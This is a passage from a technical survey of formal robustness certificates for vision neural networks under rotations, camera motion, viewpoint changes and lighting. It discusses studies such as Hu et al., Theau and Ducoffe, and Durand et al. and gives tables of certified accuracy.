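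A joint certificate normally covers a box, including every corner. In the example, the box fails because of the corner where both changes are extreme. If those extremes never coincide for a given camera, and a + b stays below 1.5, the margin never falls below 0.1 and the network is safe wherever that camera operates. A box cannot express this limit on a + b. It is more worrying when the extremes tend to occur together. Storms can bring both turbulence and dark skies, so the corner may occur more often than the separate frequencies of tilting and darkness suggest.

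Joint ranges also take a lot of computation, since the number of parts multiplies with each parameter. Dividing the range from −30° to 30° into one-degree intervals gives 60 parts, and dividing three parameters in the same way gives 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 boxes. At the speeds given earlier for MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG would take 24 minutes per digit and DeepG almost nine days. These estimates are too low, since each box is harder to enclose when more parameters vary. Two parameters over a narrow range are manageable. Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 digits for shifts of up to one pixel in both directions with 100 boxes, in 1.34 seconds per image.

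### Ranges from human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, tried to replace the judgement about visual similarity with measurements. They hold that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either, and they used answers from about 2,000 people to measure how large such changes can be.

The kinds of change were chosen from 50 transformations in two public software collections. Of these, 45 correspond to an entry in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision, and 31 of those can vary continuously. Taking one transformation per checklist entry left eight: brightness, contrast, two changes of colour, blur from poor focus, frost, random noise and JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller.

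The participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". For each of the eight changes, Hu and colleagues prepared 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs from ImageNet. Five people judged every picture, giving 80,000 answers across all eight changes. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

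The amounts of frost and of blur have no common unit, and the same amount can have opposite effects on two pictures. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one washes them out. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the damage to the picture instead of the setting of the software. They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of how much of the visual information in an original survives in a degraded copy. A VIF of 1 means that the copy is as good as the original. Their measure of visual change is

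Δ = 1 − VIF,

and they set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Values near 1 mean that almost all the information is gone.

They then sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They did this for accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers, and for consistency, meaning the share of pictures that got the same answer before and after the change. These are the resulting limits for ImageNet photographs:

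| Change | People stay accurate up to Δ = | People stay consistent up to Δ = |
|---|---|---|
| Blur from poor focus | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For brightness, their running text gives slightly different limits, 0.80 and 0.86.

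People tolerate heavy damage to a picture when they only have to say whether it contains a car. The two limits for contrast differ because people can change their answers on individual pictures while still getting about the same number right overall. The limits also depend on the kind of image. On CIFAR-10, the consistency limit for contrast was 0.86 instead of 0.28, and Hu and colleagues warn that a limit from one kind of image does not apply to another.

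To check whether the limits were stable within ImageNet, they drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and compared the results with those from the full data. The curves agreed for all eight changes. This test is fairly easy to pass, because each subset is part of the full data and the two subsets necessarily share images.

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 trained classifiers by applying random changes within the human limits, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the failures were small. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, was right on 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of the noisy ones. This drop of 0.45 percentage points has a standard error of 0.61, so the data are consistent with no drop, but passing requires evidence that there was none. Other drops were clearer, such as one CIFAR-10 network's fall from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes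 that did not reduce people's accuracy.

These tests sample the changed images, so they are not certificates. A verifier takes a range of parameter values as input, so using the human limits in a certificate would require converting the limit on Δ into such a range. The brightness values that keep Δ below 0.87 differ between photographs, so they would have to be computed for each starting image before finding an interval, or a box for several parameters, that fits inside them. The approach also does not extend to rotation, because VIF suits changes that locally fade the picture or add noise, and a rotation moves everything.

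Human limits can also be too wide or too narrow for a particular camera. They may include changes the camera never meets, such as heavy snow in the tropics, an example Hu and colleagues give. They also exclude conditions in which people see too little to decide, such as dense fog, but a vehicle may still meet fog, and its designers need to say what it does then. The task matters too, since recognising a car in a single photograph is easier than locating it on the road and judging its distance. Hu and colleagues plan to extend the method to object detection and to use the requirements as evidence in safety cases.

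### Ranges from operating limits

For angles, an engineer can base the range on how far the vehicle tilts. Theau and Ducoffe (2026) did this in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, for a system that uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's position during landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the picture, and a geometric calculation combines these with the corners' known positions on the ground to estimate where the aircraft is. Theau and Ducoffe count an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure.

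They tested roll ranges from ±2 to ±30 degrees. Ranges up to 5 degrees represent ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, which the system has to withstand. Those from 10 to 15 degrees represent heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres on approach, and those from 20 to 30 degrees represent severe wind shear or evasive action. They stop at 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank further in standard operations. They cite no source for these figures, but anyone with flight records could check them, since aircraft measure bank angle. Engstrom and colleagues also stop at 30 degrees, but they chose that limit for visual similarity.

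The ±2 degree range used by Pei and colleagues does not cover the angles caused by ordinary turbulence, and the ±5 degree range for TinyImageNet just covers them. Theau and Ducoffe do not report how often each angle occurs, and "rarely" is too vague to calculate what share of landings a given range covers.

They found no comparable basis for contrast. They include it to represent clouds and sun glare, and widen its range from 0.9–1.1 to 0.4–2.5 without explaining the numbers. In each range the upper end is roughly 1 divided by the lower end, as in Pei and colleagues' range of 0.5 to 2. This is a tidy choice for a number that multiplies pixels, but there is no reason to expect cloud to weaken contrast by the same factor by which glare strengthens it.

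Theau and Ducoffe's results show how much joint ranges matter. They tested 100 images with GeoRobust, which divides the range into boxes, runs the system at a point in each, and keeps subdividing the boxes that look most likely to contain the worst case. For rolls of up to 10 degrees combined with contrast from 0.7 to 1.4, which they describe as a realistic hazard zone, two seconds of search per image pushed the median error above 1,000 metres. So at least half of the images had a combination that made the system fail. At ±30 degrees and contrast from 0.4 to 2.5, almost every image did. The errors are this large partly because they count a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres.

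The tolerable roll also depends on the distance to the runway. At less than 2,600 metres, the search could make 90% of the images fail with rolls of around 15 degrees, while farther out it needed about 30 degrees. A single range for the whole approach hides this difference. A 90% failure rate is also a lenient threshold for an aircraft, since the roll at which 1% of images fail could be much smaller.

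GeoRobust is a search, so finding no failure for an image doesn't prove that the model is robust on that image. Theau and Ducoffe still describe a region up to 45 degrees as a guaranteed robustness zone because a search found nothing there, but they also present the search as preparation for formal verification. Within ten steps, it narrows the likely location of the worst case to less than 20% of the range. A verifier could start with that part, but it would have to cover the rest of the range to certify robustness.

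Operating limits have another advantage for angles. An aircraft's other instruments measure its roll, so a landing system could ignore the camera whenever the roll leaves the certified range. No instrument measures a contrast factor, because it is defined relative to an original image that the camera never took.

### Reporting results for many ranges

A researcher who does not know the conditions of use can report results over many ranges and let the reader choose. Theau and Ducoffe plot the share of surviving images against the roll range. Plotting certified shares the same way allows a calculation that a single number does not. The certified shares in this table are invented for illustration. The last two columns give the share of time that a normally distributed roll spends inside each range.

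| Range | Certified images | Rolls inside, standard deviation 4° | Rolls inside, standard deviation 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2° | 90% | 38.3% | 19.7% |
| ±5° | 80% | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| ±10° | 60% | 98.8% | 78.9% |
| ±15° | 30% | 100.0% | 93.9% |

Here 30% of the images have a certificate up to at least ±15 degrees, another 30% up to ±10, another 20% up to ±5, and another 10% up to ±2. If the roll does not depend on the scene, and if the starting images are level, the share of cases with a proved answer for a standard deviation of 4 degrees is at least

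0.3 × 1.000 + 0.3 × 0.988 + 0.2 × 0.789 + 0.1 × 0.383 = 79%.

For a standard deviation of 8 degrees, the same sum gives 63%. Someone who knew only the figure of 60% at ±10 degrees could guarantee just 59% for the first camera and 47% for the second. The curve gives a higher guarantee for both cameras, and the reader doesn't have to compute any new proofs.

Searching for failures over the same ranges gives a second curve above the first. Where the two curves are close, the reader knows almost exactly how robust the network is to those ranges.

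Even a full curve can miss safe regions, because a single error anywhere in a range prevents the whole range from being certified. Pei and colleagues found that a network could fail on an image at some brightness values and pass at larger ones, with no obvious pattern. But for blur, the network tended to fail at every setting above a certain level.

With several parameters, the curve becomes a surface. Theau and Ducoffe widened the ranges of roll and contrast together, so their joint results do not show what happens when the aircraft flies nearly level under a very dark sky. Six ranges for each parameter would give 36 combinations. A reader could choose the roll range from flight records, but would need to know which contrast factors a dark sky produces to choose the contrast range.

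## Camera movement and viewpoint

Flight records list an aircraft's roll in degrees, and rotating a photograph by the same angle imitates the camera's roll well. But when the aircraft's nose swings sideways (yaw) or up and down (pitch), or when the aircraft flies forward, a rotated, shifted or rescaled photograph matches the new view only in special cases.

### Movements that a flat picture can imitate

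In an ideal camera, a point X metres to the right of the optical axis (the line straight out through the middle of the lens) and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 800, a point 1 metre to the right and 10 metres ahead appears 80 pixels to the right of the centre.

Suppose the camera moves 10 centimetres to the right. Every X falls by 0.1, so each point moves 800 × 0.1/Z pixels left in the image. An object 5 metres away moves by 16 pixels and one 50 metres away by 1.6. This difference is called parallax. Shifting the whole photograph by 16 pixels puts the near object in the right place but moves the far one ten times as far as it should.

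A roll about the optical axis leaves every Z as it was and turns all the points around the axis by the same angle. The image therefore rotates exactly, whatever the distances in the scene. Most other movements have a simple counterpart only for particular scenes, or none at all:

| Camera movement | Scene | Matching change to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | Any | Rotation |
| Sideways, up or down | Flat surface facing the camera | Shift |
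| Forward | Flat surface facing the camera | Scaling |
| Sideways | Flat ground, level camera | Shear |
| Up or down | Flat ground, level camera | Vertical stretch or squeeze |
| Forward | Flat ground, level camera | None of these |
| Pitch or yaw | Any | None of these |
| Any change of position | Objects at different distances | None of these |

The entries for flat ground come from formulas that Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derived in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. Driving forward changes the image differently from a zoom. For example, if a level camera is 1.5 metres above a road, patches of road 10 and 50 metres ahead might appear 120 and 24 pixels below the horizon. After the camera moves forward by 1 metre, they are 133.3 and 24.5 pixels below it. The near patch's distance from the horizon has grown by 11% and the far patch's by 2%, so no single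 zoom factor fits both.

Rotating a picture doesn't exactly reproduce even a camera roll, because the software has to fill the corners with invented content, called padding. Rotating a square picture by 10 degrees leaves 7% of the new picture to fill, and rotating it by 30 degrees leaves 15%. Starting from a larger photograph would avoid this. A square with sides 16% longer holds every pixel needed for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't include that extra border.

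When a camera rolls, the image rotates around the point where the optical axis meets it. If a network receives a crop from the corner of a photograph, the contents of that crop therefore shift as well as rotate.

A shift is sometimes a good approximation of yaw. With f = 800, a yaw of 1 degree moves the middle of the image by 14 pixels and a point 400 pixels to the side by more than 17, so a shift misplaces parts of a wide road scene by several pixels. But a distant sign that spans 30 pixels near the centre moves uniformly to within about a hundredth of a pixel, so for such a sign a certificate for shifts is a reasonable substitute for a yaw certificate.

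### The homography

One formula covers pitch and yaw as well as all the exact cases in the table. A homography is the mapping between two camera views of one flat surface, or between any two views from a camera that only rotates. It is a 3 × 3 matrix:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K₀⁻¹

To find where a pixel (u₀, v₀) of the first view goes in the second, write it as the column (u₀, v₀, 1) and multiply by H. This gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the new position. The symbols have the following meanings:

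- K₀ and K describe the camera at the first and second view. Each holds the focal length f and the image centre (x_c, y_c), in the rows (f, 0, x_c), (0, f, y_c) and (0, 0, 1). If the same camera takes both pictures, K = K₀.
- R is the 3 × 3 matrix that rotates directions from the first camera's axes to the second's.
- t is the first camera's position as measured from the second, in metres. If the camera moves 10 centimetres to the right, t = (−0.1, 0, 0).
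- n is an arrow of length 1, perpendicular to the surface and pointing towards the first camera's side of it. The ᵀ means that it is written as a row.
- d is the distance from the first camera to the plane of the surface.

The formula works from right to left. K₀⁻¹ turns a pixel into the direction of the light ray that reached it. The bracket finds where the surface point on that ray lies as seen from the second camera, and K turns the result back into a pixel. A photograph does not record how far along the ray the point is, so the formula needs the equation of the surface. Every point P on the surface satisfies nᵀP = −d, so the movement RP + t equals (R − t nᵀ/d)P, and the unknown distance cancels in the final division.

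For a sign 5 metres away that faces the camera, n = (0, 0, −1) and d = 5. If the camera moves 10 centimetres to the right without turning, the only non-zero entry of t nᵀ/d is 0.02. Multiplying by the focal length gives 16, so H shifts the whole sign 16 pixels to the left, as before.

When a camera only rotates, t is zero and H = K R K₀⁻¹. This formula doesn't contain n or d, so it is exact for scenes of any depth. Vehicles rarely rotate around their camera's lens, though. If the camera is 2 metres ahead of the point around which a car turns, a yaw of 1 degree also moves the camera 3.5 centimetres sideways, which shifts an object 5 metres away by another 5.6 pixels in the image.

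When the camera changes position, the formula is exact only for points on the chosen surface. Suppose the sign stands in front of a building 50 metres away. The 10-centimetre move uncovers a strip of the building about 14 pixels wide along one edge of the sign and hides a similar strip along the other. The original photograph does not contain the uncovered strip, so no formula that only rearranges its pixels can produce it.

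How much this matters depends on the depth of the scene. Moving the camera b metres sideways produces a parallax of f × b × (1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂) pixels between objects at distances Z₁ and Z₂. For the camera above, a 10-centimetre move produces 2.7 pixels of parallax between objects at 5 and 6 metres but only 0.27 between objects at 50 and 60 metres. A runway seen from far away is close to the ideal case, unlike a street full of parked cars.

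Video stabilization software has the same limit because it must estimate the camera's movement from the images. *CamFlow+* (2026) introduces a more flexible model of that movement. In its comparisons, methods that fit one homography to the whole frame left more ghosting in scenes with parallax.

### Certificates for homographies

Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, put homographies into the kind of certificate that other researchers had built for flat rotations. They assume that the scene is one flat surface, that nothing blocks the view of it, and that the camera's lens distortion is known and corrected. For a yaw of ψ, the value of the pixel at (u, v) then comes from the original image at the horizontal position

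u₀ = x_c + f × (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),

with a similar formula for the vertical position. From there the method follows the same steps as DeepG, except that each bound consists of two line segments instead of one, so that it follows the pixel's curve more closely.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from an annual verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections. One collection, GTSRB, contains photographs of German traffic signs. The angles range from 0 to 5 degrees in one direction only, and the changes of position range from 0 to 1 metre.

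| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Up or down | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll and sideways movement have the highest certified shares. Durand and colleagues point out that these reduce to a rotation and a shear, which are common in training and which per-pixel bounds approximate better. Someone who saw only the roll figures, which correspond to ordinary rotation certificates, would greatly overestimate how well these networks withstand pitch and yaw.

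However, the degrees in this table have no physical meaning, because neither MNIST nor the CIFAR-10 files include camera poses or focal lengths. Durand and colleagues therefore chose focal lengths that made the changes look reasonable and similar across the datasets. The same rotation changes the picture by different amounts depending on the focal length f. In an image 28 pixels wide, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the centre by 2.4 pixels if f = 28 and by 8.7 pixels if f = 100. The distances in metres likewise depend on an assumed camera height.

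The assumed focal length also affects the comparison between roll and yaw. Durand and colleagues report that their yaw formula breaks down only at angles of 72 degrees or more, which implies that each picture spans about 36 degrees. With that field of view, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the centre of an MNIST image by almost 4 pixels, while a roll of 5 degrees leaves the centre in place and moves the corners by less than 2. Much of the gap between 61% and 25% may therefore come from yaw moving pixels farther, rather than from the change of perspective. The study does not compare the two rotations at equal pixel displacement, which would separate these effects.

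The share of certified MNIST images falls quickly as the yaw range grows:

| Yaw range, from 0° to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this fall reflects real errors and some reflects looser bounds over wider ranges. Durand and colleagues suggest dividing the range into smaller parts but give no results for this. They also report no search for actual errors, so the zero at 10 degrees does not show that the network fails on every digit.

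Time limits add to the uncertainty. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 6 of 100 images for yaw and ran out of time on 50. On the traffic signs, it ran out of time 178 times over the six movements. The remaining traffic-sign cases ended in a violation of the bounds, though a real viewpoint might not be able to cause it. Durand and colleagues take the zeros as evidence of brittleness. The same kind of network had been fragile even to faint pixel noise in earlier competitions, which gives their interpretation some support.

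Programming mistakes are a risk here, as with other certificates. The paper's list of corrections has an April 2026 entry for a term that was missing from the Lipschitz constant in the code. If that constant is too small, the lines may not enclose the curve.

### Padding

A yaw of 5 degrees at the assumed focal length brings new scene into more than a tenth of the picture's width, and the formula fills that strip with padding. Durand and colleagues compared five ways of doing this on CIFAR-10:

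| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Repeat the edge pixels | Mirror the picture | Wrap around from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0° to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

For the narrower range, changing the padding from black to mirrored raises the certified share by 8 points with the same movement and network. The black border is an unfamiliar feature that can mislead the network. On the traffic signs, mirrored padding makes no difference, so borders do not explain the zeros there.

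No choice in this table reproduces what a camera would see, since the strip could contain a pedestrian or another sign. A certificate with mirrored padding covers only images with mirrored edges. It applies to a real camera only if the contents of the strip don't affect the network's answer, which the certificate does not prove.

Researchers sometimes choose the padding to suit the proof. Li and colleagues certify shifts with mirrored padding because their theorem requires two successive shifts to have the same effect as a single shift by their total. Black padding breaks this rule, because shifting a picture three pixels to the right and then three to the left replaces three of its original columns with black ones.

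### A runway classifier

The flat-surface assumption suits a runway, and Durand and colleagues also certified a network that detects whether a runway is visible during an approach. They trained it on LARD, a public collection of landing images, after shrinking every image to 32 × 32 pixels. They labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and as showing none if it covered less than 1, and they left out the rest. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly.

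Only 16% of the test images received a certificate for position changes of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. Training included random rotations and perspective changes but no method aimed at provable robustness.

The 16% is surprising. If the small picture spans 45 degrees, a sideways move of 10 centimetres shifts ground 100 metres away by 0.04 pixels, too little for a person to notice. Perhaps the network's answer is unusually sensitive, the bounds are loose, or the calculation placed the camera much lower than an aircraft on approach. The published description does not give the height used, so the result is weak evidence about any real landing. The certified range is also too short to extend from one picture to the next, since an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds.

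### Certificates that use a model of the scene

A program with a three-dimensional model of the scene can draw the view from a new camera position with the right parallax, including surfaces that were hidden before. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that measured human vision, used this approach in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. Their scene model is a point cloud, a dense set of coloured points with known positions. To draw a picture, the program projects all the points into the camera and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it.

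They combine this with randomized smoothing. The classifier looks at 1,000 views of the scene from randomly moved cameras and returns the most common answer. The program draws each view afresh from the point cloud, so two successive movements give exactly the same picture as the combined movement. This removes the interpolation error that complicates smoothing for flat rotations. Let θ be the angle of a rotation around a fixed axis, let t_x, t_y and t_z be the changes of position, and let each σ be the spread of the random movements of that kind. With p_A and p_B as the vote shares defined earlier, the answer stays the same as long as

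√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The certified set is an ellipsoid, so it covers a camera that uses its full allowance for one movement alone, or about 70% of its allowance for each of two movements at once, but not the full allowance for both.

The tests took place in MetaRoom, a simulated room of 3 by 3 metres in which one of 20 objects stands on a table about 2.8 metres from the camera. The points in the cloud are 2.5 millimetres apart. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on randomly moved views, with one movement at a time and 99% confidence:

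| Movement | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8% |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 96.7% |

Here yaw is the easiest movement, whereas Durand and colleagues found it among the hardest. The order evidently depends on the network, its training and the method. The degrees here are meaningful, unlike those in the earlier table, because the focal length and the distances are known.

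The method requires a point cloud of the entire room, and the room must not change after the scan. Each decision also requires views from many camera positions for the vote. A robot takes one picture at a time, so it has to move its camera or render the other views from the stored model.

The group also tried voting on a real robot arm with a camera in its hand, using six objects and 114 camera positions. They measured the share of positions where the classifier was right at all ten sampled movements within 1.25 centimetres or 2.5 degrees. Voting raised this share by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the movement, a gain of at most four positions. They did not compute certificates in this test.

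*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, uses fewer views and adds random noise to the pixels instead of moving the camera. As the camera moves along a line, each pixel shows the same point for a short stretch, then switches abruptly to another. If the program draws views at steps shorter than the shortest stretch, then at any position in between, each pixel has its value from one of the two neighbouring views. The difference between those two views therefore limits how much any view in between can differ from either one, and pixel noise large enough to cover that difference gives the certificate.

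For movements of up to 1 centimetre forward or back, this method needed 3,500 views instead of 10,000. Its certified accuracy was 39.2% with a program that removes noise from images, compared with 49.1% for voting over camera movements. In the earlier paper, the voting method reached 81.7% for ten times the distance. It probably did worse in the later comparison because the networks were trained to handle pixel noise, not camera movement. For yaw of up to a quarter of a degree, the new method's certified accuracy was about 15% without the noise-removing program.

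One version of the method needs only the points visible from a single position, which a depth camera can supply. Hu and colleagues then have to assume that, from any camera position in the range, each hidden point lands within δ pixels of a visible point that is at least as near to the camera. Their formula for the step between views subtracts 2δ from a distance that is never more than one pixel, so δ has to be less than half a pixel. The sign in front of the building violates the assumption, because the 10 centimetre move uncovers a strip 14 pixels wide. So a single depth image is enough only where a movement uncovers almost nothing new. Hu and colleagues list the need for this assumption as a limitation, along with the simplified image rendering and the lack of real-world tests.

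Researchers have also tried to replace the 99% confidence with certainty. A 2023 workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, divides the range of camera movement into very small pieces and encloses every pixel value between linear bounds, so that an ordinary verifier can finish the proof. Current benchmarks of this kind cover only tiny movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a MetaRoom task with movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A rotation that small shifts an image 56 pixels wide by less than a thousandth of a pixel. The task is useful for comparing verifiers, but a camera on a real robot moves much more than this.

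### Estimating the camera's position with a guarantee

Some researchers use the image to prove where the camera is, rather than to prove that a model's answer stays the same when the camera moves. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) do this in *Perception with Guarantees* for a camera that sees a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings.

Before it receives a picture, the program divides all possible camera poses (positions and directions) into boxes. For each box, it marks every pixel the object could cover from some pose in the box. When a picture arrives, the program discards each box whose marked pixels do not contain the whole object. In the remaining boxes, it removes poses that could not have produced the positions of the object's corners in the picture. If the assumptions hold, the poses left are certain to include the true one.

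The program needs the object's outline and the camera's focal length, although it can allow for some uncertainty in both. It works on images in which every pixel is either on or off, taken from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness at each pixel. It assumes that at most a fixed number of pixels are wrong and that noise erases no pixels along the object's edges. If the program discards every box, some assumption has failed, but an assumption may also have failed when boxes remain.

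In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train a neural network to estimate pose from images and prove a limit on its error. They first build another network that draws the target object from any pose. Its parameters come directly from the camera's geometry and the object's shape, so it needs no training. They use it to generate training images for the pose estimator and to prove the error limit.

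The limit applies to poses within a chosen region from which the whole object is visible, and to pictures that differ from the drawn ones by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Poses that are far apart must also produce different pictures, which rules out some orientations of symmetrical objects. For example, a plain octagon looks the same after a roll of 45 degrees. Santa Cruz and colleagues handle other things in view by adding a certified detector that finds the object first.

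These guarantees are in metres and degrees, so an engineer can compare them directly with the width of a runway. They work because the object is flat and its exact outline is known in advance. They don't apply to a pedestrian or a fallen tree, for which no such outline exists.

### When the network steers

When a network controls a vehicle, its outputs affect what the camera sees next. This is called a closed loop. A proof about a single image is not enough here, because a small steering error changes the next view, which may cause a larger error. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) follow this process through time for simple simulated machines in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*.

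One of these is Acrobot, a pair of linked arms. Suppose the first arm's angle is known only to be between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's between 10 and 13. The program cuts the picture into layers, one for each arm and one for the background. It rotates each arm through its range of angles and also moves the second arm with the end of the first. It then stacks the layers, with the front arm covering whatever is behind it, and computes linear bounds on every pixel. From these it computes bounds on the network's action, then on the arms' next positions, and repeats the process from those positions. The bounds at each step may include positions the arms cannot reach, and these carry over to the next step.

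Stacking the layers handles the covering and uncovering that a single homography cannot. However, the program needs a separate cut-out picture of each part, a rule for finding the part's place in the image from the machine's state, and equations for how the machine moves. Estornell and colleagues contrast this with NNLander-VeriF, an earlier tool for landing aircraft, which derives limits on the picture from a continuous range of camera poses but allows only a rotation combined with a shift. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) addresses the related problem of which actions a robot's control network can choose when its view changes.

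The parts of Acrobot move in a plane that faces a fixed camera, so flat rotations and shifts describe their motion exactly. A camera on a car moves through a scene with depth, so each object's layer would change shape as well as position when the viewpoint changes.

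## Lighting, weather and the camera's own processing

A fixed camera takes different pictures over the course of a day as the sun moves, clouds pass and the camera adjusts its settings. Light and weather act on the scene before the camera produces an image file, whereas certificates for brightness, contrast, hue and blur, which seem to be made for these changes, use formulas that change the numbers in a finished file.

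### From light to pixel values

A surface reflects part of the light that falls on it towards the camera. Each pixel of the sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the three settings that control the picture's brightness. A longer exposure time gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture (the opening of the lens) also gathers more light but leaves a smaller range of distances in focus. A higher ISO amplifies the signal and makes noise more visible. In automatic mode, the camera chooses all three.

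Some noise is unavoidable because light arrives as separate photons and their number varies randomly. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average typically deviates by √10,000 = 100, or 1%. With a sixteenth of the light, it collects 625 on average and typically deviates by 25, or 4%. Amplifying the signal restores the brightness but also amplifies the noise.

Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and the sensor records anything beyond the limit as the maximum. This is clipping. The camera then applies a tone curve, which brightens dark areas. A common approximation is

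v = s^(1/2.2),

where s is the recorded light from 0 to 1 and v is the pixel value. Real cameras often use more complicated curves, and some adjust different parts of the picture separately. The camera also balances the colours, reduces noise, rounds every value to one of 256 levels and usually compresses the file.

A certified formula for brightness or contrast is applied after all these steps, so it cannot restore information they removed. For example, two clouds that send the sensor 1.5 and 3 times the most light it can record both have the pixel value 1. If the light falls by half, the first cloud sends 0.75 of the maximum and its pixel value drops to 0.88, while the second stays at 1. No formula that darkens the brighter photograph can produce this difference, because both clouds have the same pixel value there.

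### The certified formulas and their scores

Mohapatra and colleagues treat a change of colour or brightness as an extra layer in front of the classifier. The layer takes the parameter, such as a change of hue, and outputs the changed pixels, so a verifier built for ordinary networks can handle the layer and the classifier together. They do this for hue (a colour's position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 360 degrees), saturation (how vivid the colour is), lightness, brightness and contrast.

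On a small CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues certified hue changes of about 108 degrees on average, and a grid search found errors at about 118 degrees. On a network for German traffic signs, the figures were 139 and 143 degrees. The certified ranges are therefore close to the largest possible. However, the proofs cover only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and a certificate against every wrong class would often cover a smaller range.

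A hue change of 108 degrees turns red almost into green, far more than daylight ever does. Yet the hue formula can't produce a very common change of colour. A street lamp or a low sun gives off more red light than blue, so it tints a grey road orange. A grey pixel has equal red, green and blue values, and the formulas for hue, saturation and lightness keep them equal at every setting. Even a wide certified range of hue therefore doesn't cover the orange tint.

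Smoothing methods work on larger networks, but their basic theorem requires transformations that compose exactly, and many blurs do not. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate the blur and adds random noise inside that network, which makes the theorem apply. The imitation is imperfect, so the guarantee shrinks. If the imitation is always within ε of the actual blur, a certified range R becomes at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the imitating network but not on the classifier.

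With this method, Hao and colleagues certified 25.0% of CIFAR-10 images against blur from poor focus, 39.7% against rotational blur, 44.6% against zoom blur and 82.5% against changes in brightness and contrast. When they searched for failures under the focus blur, the classifier was still right on only 25.5% of the images. The low score therefore comes almost entirely from real errors, and a better proof could raise it by at most half a percentage point. The blur strengths are settings in a program and are not matched to a particular lens.

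Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, compute numerically how fast the vote can change as the parameters change, which lets them certify several changes at once. They tested 500 ImageNet photographs, at a confidence level of 99.9%:

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (added to each pixel) | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% |
| Contrast (multiplies each pixel) | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% |
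| Gamma (raises each pixel to a power) | 1 to 2 | 66% |
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 4 | 59% |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4 and −0.4 to 0.4 | 62% |
| Brightness and shift | −0.2 to 0.2 and up to 56 pixels | 46% |
| Shift, blur, brightness and contrast | up to 3 pixels, 1 to 3, −0.1 to 0.1, 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% |
| Contrast and shift | 0.8 to 1.2 and up to 25 pixels | 9% |

The scores for single changes are roughly twice the best ImageNet figure for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Scores fall sharply when a shift is combined with a change of contrast. Korzh and colleagues explain that the random copies then differ so much that the right class often gets less than half of the vote, in which case their method gives no certificate. The classifier may therefore be robust on some of the images that get no certificate.

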